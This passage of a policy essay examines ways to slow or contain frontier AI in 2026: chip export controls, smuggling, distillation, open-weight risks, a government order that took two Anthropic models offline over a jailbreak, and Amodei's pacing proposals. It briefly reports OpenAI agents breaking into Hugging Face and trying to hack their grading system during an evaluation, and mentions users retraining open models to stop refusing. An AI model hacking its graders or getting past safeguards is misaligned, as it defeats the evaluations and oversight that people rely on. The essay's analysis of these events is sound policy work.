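The strikes also did not show what would happen if one nuclear power attacked another's homeland. The United States and Iran were already at war, and the datacentres were in other countries. China would face a much greater risk if it bombed a datacentre in Virginia in peacetime.

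The response in the Gulf resembles the response to several of the attacks on nuclear programmes. AWS told customers to leave the damaged facilities, and the United Arab Emirates began considering underground datacentres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If anyone found an affordable way to put frontier datacentres underground, rivals would lose one of their most reliable means of stopping a recursion.

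## What controls on chips and models have done to the pace of AI

Supply controls can work on people whom threats of sabotage would not deter. The main precedent is nuclear nonproliferation, which has restricted nuclear weapons for more than fifty years while letting civilian nuclear technology spread.

### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons took effect in 1970. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they let inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, they keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and can trade in fuel and equipment. The five nuclear-weapon states also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

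Controls on suppliers came later. In 1974 India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions.

In 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, while about 30 generate electricity from nuclear power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty isn't the only reason. Bombs were expensive, and American protection gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own. Still, this history shows that many countries can benefit from a dangerous technology without all of them turning it into a weapon.

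The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to slow the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1970, when the treaty took effect, and more than 60,000 by the mid-1980s. If AI nonproliferation followed this pattern, it would limit who had the most dangerous systems and hardly affect how fast the leaders improved theirs.

AI is also harder to contain than nuclear weapons. The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, but his customers still needed years to build and run thousands of delicate centrifuges. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

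Civil and dangerous uses of AI also run on the same chips. Centrifuges can make either reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can tell which by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Reactor fuel is usually 3–5% uranium-235, and bomb material is about 90%. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it has helped to train a hacking model or answered schoolchildren's questions.

Physics sets roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. If it falls by two-thirds a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 370 in three years and 14 in six. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. They want governments to use the time it gains to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

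### How AI nonproliferation would work

Compute security would require sellers to get a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit datacentres and use tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there. They would also confirm that owners had scrapped the chips they reported as obsolete.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest updating chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them, so that the chips report their location and need regular permission to keep operating, much as an owner can disable a stolen phone. Chips could also be set to connect only to chips on an approved list. A smuggler with thousands of working chips might then be unable to combine them into a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

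The case for focusing on chips is that they are physical objects and that AI performance depends heavily on them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark scores. The correlation is a good reason to think that a group with few chips will struggle to train a frontier model. It is less relevant to a group that has stolen one, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

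Information security is supposed to prevent the theft of model weights. Some of the threat comes from insiders who believe everyone should have access to AI. Companies would give access to the weights only to employees who needed it, and governments would help them vet staff and warn them about hackers' methods. A company could also announce that it had hidden backdoors in its weights, whether or not it had, to make thieves wary of using the weights.

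To prevent misuse by customers, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and build in "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests it is working on weapons. Identity checks would let a genuine virologist use capabilities withheld from anonymous customers. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to test these safeguards but prefer legal liability to licensing, because good practice changes too quickly for most agencies to keep up.

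A company that followed all the proposed controls would have higher costs and some annoyed customers, but it could still train a better model. The controls would therefore barely affect the pace of frontier AI, but they would slow its spread, which matters more for preventing terrorism.

### Terrorists or China

Hendrycks and colleagues aim their nonproliferation measures at rogue actors. They describe the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as uniting powers to keep bomb material from terrorists, but its obligations concern which states may have nuclear weapons. In that respect, the treaty is more like American export controls, which also target a state, than like the measures they propose.

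Those controls are meant to hold back China as well as smaller adversaries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the stated purpose of a rule issued in November 2026 is to make it harder for companies based in "countries of concern" to train advanced AI on American chips. The rule applies to more than 20 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, North Korea and Iran.

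Even *Superintelligence Strategy* does not clearly separate the two aims. Its example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and sends them on to China, which is not a small pariah state. The paper also expresses hope that China will guard its own chips like nuclear bomb material, as the United States wanted Russia to guard its uranium after the Soviet collapse. Chinese officials may be less willing to cooperate with the United States on guarding chips while it is trying to stop China from buying the best ones.

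Leaks in chip controls matter much more when the target is a terrorist group than when it is a superpower, even though terrorists were supposed to be the easier target. Suppose China wants a million advanced chips and controls stop 95% of them. China gets 50,000, which leaves it seriously short. A terrorist group that needs only 100 chips to run a stolen model could get them from a tiny fraction of that leak. So leaky controls can still hold back a superpower's AI industry while doing little against terrorists.

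### Chip sales to China

The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, tightened the rules several times, and later relaxed them in part. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) explains that from 15 January the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began to consider each application separately. Exporters had to show there was enough supply for American customers, have the chips tested in the United States and guard against unauthorised remote use. More advanced chips remained off limits.

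Few H200s arrived at first. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress on 14 July that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The department was apparently not the main obstacle. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

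The Chinese government was restricting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first H200s, but that each had to keep most of its American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside mainland China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by November several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume.

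According to Reuters, Beijing imposed the restrictions because it wanted to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies needed more computing power. A government that expected someone to reach superintelligence within a year or two would be unlikely to leave 600,000 good chips in storage, so the decision is another sign that Beijing expects gradual competition. But it could also have been a bargaining tactic, or a precaution against chips that the United States might be able to track or disable.

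American controls have probably slowed Chinese AI development, though by late 2026 China itself was adding to the shortage of chips. The controls have also led Chinese companies to seek computing power abroad and to buy more chips from Chinese manufacturers, which helps those manufacturers pay to develop better ones.

The controls have done little to slow the world's most advanced AI, since American companies build it. Nvidia's licensed sales to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter ending in October, about 2% of the $115.8 billion in total revenue reported in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). When chips are scarce, one that Nvidia can't sell to China may go to an American developer, which would slightly speed up work on the most advanced AI.

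### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The highest figure would have been enough for several frontier training runs, though the lowest would have made little difference.

Prosecutors have caught some of the smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. On the same day, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

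A larger case, still open a year later, involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from datacentres in Southeast Asia. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Singapore had investigated possible false declarations about servers exported to Malaysia, and that Malaysia was making its own inquiries.

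Diplomacy may have delayed restrictions on exports to Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to impose them, and Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have been trying to avoid a "blow up" with China. A government that uses chip controls for both security and bargaining will sometimes have to choose between enforcing them and keeping a truce.

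Chinese companies don't have to smuggle chips if they can use them abroad. In May 2026 the Commerce Department said that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had needed a licence since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). The guidance limited new supplies but did not require legitimate datacentre operators to stop using the chips they already had (BIS, 2026).

The November 2026 rule goes further by covering rented computing power. Foreign datacentres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify the final users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. According to Johnson, companies with sales under way had 90 days to obtain these licences. This may be the most important recent tightening, because a chip in Malaysia can train a model for a company in Beijing without entering China. The rule is too recent to have had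 a measurable effect.

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to build location checks into advanced chips and report any that are diverted. In mid-November 2026 the Associated Press still listed chip tracking among the proposals in the Senate. By then the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

Location checks would make smuggling harder, but they might also persuade China to stop buying American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over whether its H20 chips contained hidden tracking or shut-off functions. Nvidia denied that they did. If the United States made such functions compulsory, China would have another reason to favour its own chips, which the United States could neither track nor withhold.

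### Whether holding China back protects the balance

Despite four years of controls, Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI calculated at the start of 2026 that China's best models had trailed America's by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese models were still some months behind at the end of 2026. This suggests that the controls have not produced anything like a strategic monopoly. It doesn't show that they failed, because China might have caught up or taken the lead without them.

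Even a modest effect could add up. If China starts seven months behind and a chip shortage makes its progress 20% slower than America's, the gap will be about 14 months after three years. American officials might see this as a safety margin and Chinese officials as the beginning of a permanent disadvantage.

The argument that controls help the balance is that China would struggle to run a recursion if it were short of chips, so the United States has less reason to fear a surprise and less need to rush. Amodei relies on this reasoning when he calls for both a slowdown and continued chip restrictions.

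But this requires the leader to use its lead to slow down. If it keeps racing, the controls remove the competitor most able to stop it from gaining a decisive advantage. China could no longer rely on its own AI to keep up, so sabotage would become more attractive to it. The controls could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous. Nvidia's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, and if China cannot buy them, it has less to lose from a war that destroys the factories.

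The controls probably weaken the balance between states more than they protect it, judging by what the Trump administration has said about staying ahead. They have done limited damage because some restricted technology still gets past them and Chinese engineers have adapted. Stronger controls on China would need some commitment about how the United States would use its lead, and current policy includes no such commitment.

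### Distillation

A developer short of chips can use distillation to learn from a stronger model instead of discovering everything itself. The stronger "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and the developer trains a "student" model on the results. An answer that took a lot of compute to produce can then be reused many times.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve one of Alibaba's Qwen models. By 2026 Chinese companies were selling software to automate this process, known as distillation, and the government was encouraging it as a way to make AI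 cheap enough for factories.

AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that an earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that researchers linked to China's armed forces had also trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is legal and common in other countries, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. When American officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property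 theft but made no firm commitments.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The second view seems more likely for the most capable models. As AsiaOne explains, distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. But both sides have an interest in their answer, since American officials can blame copying for a gap that their chip controls failed to widen, while Chinese developers would rather take credit for their own work. The documents that Reuters examined show that distillation is widespread, but not how far behind Chinese models would be without it. If American companies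 managed to block most of it, the gap over the following year would be much better evidence.

Distillation affects the pace of AI mainly by helping followers catch up. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Distillation may even help the balance between states, because a larger lead gives the follower more to copy. In Abraham and colleagues' game-theory model, countries have less reason to race when second place is nearly as good as first.

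This protection would disappear in a recursion, because a company can only distil a model it can query, and the developer could keep its newest models to itself. Distillation therefore narrows the ordinary gap, which few governments would fight over, but not the sudden one that worries Hendrycks and colleagues.

### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to distil or steal the model. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only if they apply at the right points. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow way to regulate publication itself. American law also would not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

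Publishing weights also removes several safeguards against misuse. Suppose refusal training, filters and identity checks would each independently stop 90% of attempts to misuse a model. Only one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. Someone who runs a downloaded copy faces no filters or identity checks, so one attempt in ten would get through, and more if the user trained the model to stop refusing.

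Developers can still try to keep dangerous skills out of a model before they publish it. Moonshot, a Chinese company, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement.

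The small effect is unsurprising because a model that is very good at programming will be fairly good at finding flaws in programs. People who download the weights can also train the model on the removed material. Removing it may make casual misuse harder but would probably not stop a competent criminal group.

It is still encouraging that a leading Chinese company gave up some capability to limit misuse, apparently without a treaty or an American threat. This fits the argument that China has its own reasons to keep dangerous AI from small groups. The precaution did not noticeably slow Moonshot. The company published the weights on 4 November, and a month later Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on one capability index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

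The proposed ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist would still let developers build such models and sell access to them, so it would affect who could use them without supervision more than how fast AI advanced. It would slow researchers and small companies that rely on free models. The ban would have to include China to have much effect, and no such agreement exists.

### When export controls took two models offline

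On 12 June 2026 the American government applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. It ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most powerful models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

The US order restricted who could use the models but did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because, according to Khawam, it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

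Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards. It apparently consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix any flaws. Anthropic said a demonstration of the jailbreak had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

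Anthropic had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. Nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks, but the company did not think any developer could prevent every narrow one. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process. It warned that withdrawing models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt" new releases by frontier companies if the same standard applied to everyone.

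This was one side's account of a dispute, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But the warning describes a real problem with strict nonproliferation. If safeguards must be perfect before a company can release a model, and perfect safeguards are impossible, controls on misuse become a ban on new models.

The government let Anthropic partially restore Mythos 5 in late June and lifted the controls on June 30 (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Worldwide access to Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). The interruption had lasted 19 days.

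It halted customers' access to two models for less than three weeks, and some customers presumably switched to a competitor. Anthropic's other models remained available. There is little sign that the interruption slowed AI development for long, and METR found in its October assessment that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

The order had more influence on how companies release models. Later in June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the government, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that the government has not published the framework behind it.

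A longer order could have affected research directly. Many researchers at American AI companies are foreign nationals, and the directive barred those at Anthropic from using the company's best models. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a company whose staff lost access for a year would probably fall behind, even if it were still allowed to train new models.

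## Whether the frontier can be slowed without being stopped

Controls on chips and models mostly affect who gets advanced AI. In September 2026 the head of a leading company proposed slowing the leaders themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for building AI at a balanced rate and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Of the approaches tried so far, this comes closest to a middle course between racing and halting, and it relies on consent, unlike MAIM, which relies on threats.

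### Why Amodei wants to slow down

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

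Amodei changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The speedup came mainly from AI helping to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement even while people still direct the work, and reserves "full" recursive self-improvement for something like an intelligence recursion.

The other development came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation and tried to hack the system that graded them. METR found that about 700 agents took part. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

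His plan has three steps, which depend on different people.

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Each company, or Congress for all of them | Anthropic has started |
| Shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with government support | A voluntary accord on audits, but no shared limit |
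| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Mainly the United States and China | Talks and an incident channel, but no limit |

### What Anthropic has done by itself

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that evaluators had begun work at Anthropic and announced two measures that affect the pace of the company's research.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, and was not responding to an incident.

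Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. But outsiders can't easily tell how much work the delay held back. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. The evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic let them publish how it used its chips before and during the delay.

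The other measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50 km/h, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the offered speed to 85 km/h.

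Häggström supposes that recursive self-improvement might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic's voluntary wait of fourteen days per generation would then add 84 days, far less than the extra year or two that Amodei says he wants. The proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540 days, which might be enough.

A waiting period also has more effect as research speeds up. If one generation takes *T* days to produce the next, adding a wait of *w* days cuts the speed to *T* / (*T* + *w*) of what it was.

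| Days per generation without a wait | Speed left with a 14-day wait | Speed left with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 93% | 71% |
| 60 | 81% | 44% |
| 10 | 42% | 12% |

At today's speeds a 14-day wait would barely matter, but it would more than halve the speed of a recursion that produced a new generation every 10 days. Such a wait suits a policy of steady progress, because it mostly restrains sudden jumps. But the effects in the table are upper limits, because people and older models would continue their research during the wait, and a company could make each generation a bigger improvement on the last.

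### What the other companies said

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, responded to Dario Amodei's September essay with "Dario is right". Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. Musk and Altman agreed with Amodei, but neither offered a limit that anyone could check.

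On 29 September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Audits could help verify a slowdown, but companies could comply with the accord while developing AI as fast as possible.

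A rival came closest to proposing a limit on 22 November, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), a record of the company's progress in pretraining. He proposed "common limits" that developers would commit to "not crossing" until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Altman said that agreeing on such limits would be "very wise". But when critics raised technical problems, three people at OpenAI replied that this wasn't yet a specific proposal, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

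Anthropic responded within two weeks. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own pretraining record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and said he was eager to work on shared measures. Companies rarely give competitors this kind of information, so the exchange is modest evidence that one company's openness can encourage another's. Neither company has said at what level it would stop.

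### Finding a common measure

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of *N* tokens, log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss) is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the last term is for the final token. Lower is better. At a log-perplexity of 0.69, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half, assuming natural logarithms. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reach about 0.68 to 0.7, though he does not know what they will be.

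A shared limit would need to be adjusted for how each company divides text into tokens. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage and the log probabilities add up to −100 for both. If one company's system divides the passage into 145 tokens and the other's into 170, the first model scores 0.69 and the second scores 0.59, which makes the second seem much more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would bind Anthropic first. Dividing by the number of characters instead would largely solve this.

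Improvements made after pretraining are harder to deal with. Reinforcement learning, for example, can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

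Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that capability scores among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure would transfer exactly, since companies facing such a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

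Halving the pace would still be a considerable slowdown, but Kaplan and Lorica both see the limit as incomplete. Lorica relays Anthropic's concern that it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Once the limit rose, they might then advance in a sudden jump rather than steadily.

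Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, would prefer to cap the compute that companies use for AI research, or failing that, to require a delay between building a model and using it. A compute cap would restrain research as well as training, and it would be easier to verify because existing tools are better at counting chips than at determining what the chips are used for.

### Consent compared with coercion

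Pacing avoids some of MAIM's worst problems. Evaluators inside a company can ask its staff what the AI systems are doing instead of inferring it from satellite pictures. A mistake by these evaluators causes an unnecessary delay, whereas a foreign government's mistake could start a war. Companies can also adjust a slowdown by a few weeks at a time, which is more precise than anyone can be when sabotaging a datacentre.

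But the voluntary version doesn't punish a company that stops cooperating. A developer under MAIM holds back because it expects an attack, while under pacing it has to believe that its competitors are holding back too. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, illustrates why a worried company may not stop by itself. If it thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well when it leads and 60% when someone else does, it will expect stopping alone to make everyone less safe. If every company reasons this way, they could all want a slowdown and still keep racing, much like the countries in Abraham and colleagues' model.

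American companies also risk breaking antitrust law if they coordinate. The law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

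By early December the suit was only 11 weeks old and had had little time to settle the law. The subscribers will probably have to show that there was an actual agreement, and public statements of sympathy seem weak evidence of one. Pachocki's common limits would be more open to legal challenge if companies adopted them jointly. Kaplan says labs could adopt them "individually", which might be easier to defend but gives each company less assurance about what the others will do.

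A law limiting the pace of AI development would remove much of this antitrust difficulty, because companies that obey the same legal limit have not colluded to set it. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

### What happened to the pace

The companies did not visibly slow their releases after September. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on 12 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 the same month. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Musk predicted on 10 November that xAI's Grok 5 would overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months.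 The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba also released models, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max respectively.

Release dates are a poor test of Amodei's proposal, because companies prepare models for months before launching them. Some of the models released in the autumn must have been well into development when he published his first essay. He had also predicted that progress would "still seem fast", and nobody knows how many models the companies would have released otherwise.

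OpenAI's pretraining record shows the pace before the essay in more detail. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed this record for METR. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. Cotra and colleagues plotted each model's log-perplexity against its release date and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, leaving out an unreleased internal model.

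Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, it would fall by about 0.12 in nine months, compared with about 0.07 in the three years before the breakpoint.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved much faster in 2026, but it doesn't show that AI as a whole was advancing seven times as fast. The 13 models all come from one company, and the slope of the steeper line depends on the few that came after February. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledged that its code sample was small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the graph's shape was a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this.

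OpenAI may also have been catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI was catching up, the steep fall may flatten once it has used up its backlog of improvements. The fall could also continue if AI is now finding new improvements as quickly as people apply the old ones.

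Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR note of 5 December about two broader capability indexes, which show a less dramatic change without the sudden break. METR hypothesises that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The recent acceleration in the index data may also have a cause other than AI-assisted research. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that its pseudonymous author began in 2024, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their speed once, OpenAI in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic might then have sped up because it adopted the same technique later. Epoch AI also found an acceleration on three of the four measures it examined, around the time the first reasoning models appeared.

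Results from everyday work are less impressive still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with OpenAI's internal data on the length of tasks its AI could complete 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times too high. The tasks it could complete got longer between June and October, but much more slowly than the forecasts implied.

The timing matters more than the exact speed in the dispute over pacing. The break in OpenAI's record came seven months before Amodei's first essay, so it can help explain why he wanted to slow down, but it can't show whether anyone did. In early December, his second essay was less than a week old and Anthropic's delay was due to last into January. A fair test would need at least another generation of models, with published figures from several companies.

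### Companies policing themselves

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead and preparing to go public. Karpf would not trust companies to write their own rules. Amodei cites supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but Karpf replies that banks accept the supervisors only because the government requires it.

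Pay is another problem. Karpf says that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff sitting next to them will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluators as well as Anthropic pays its staff, the evaluators are hardly independent. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it audited.

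METR's October assessment gives some support to both sides. Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the public version, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where they depended on the missing evidence. Readers still have to take part of the assessment on trust, but they know how much.

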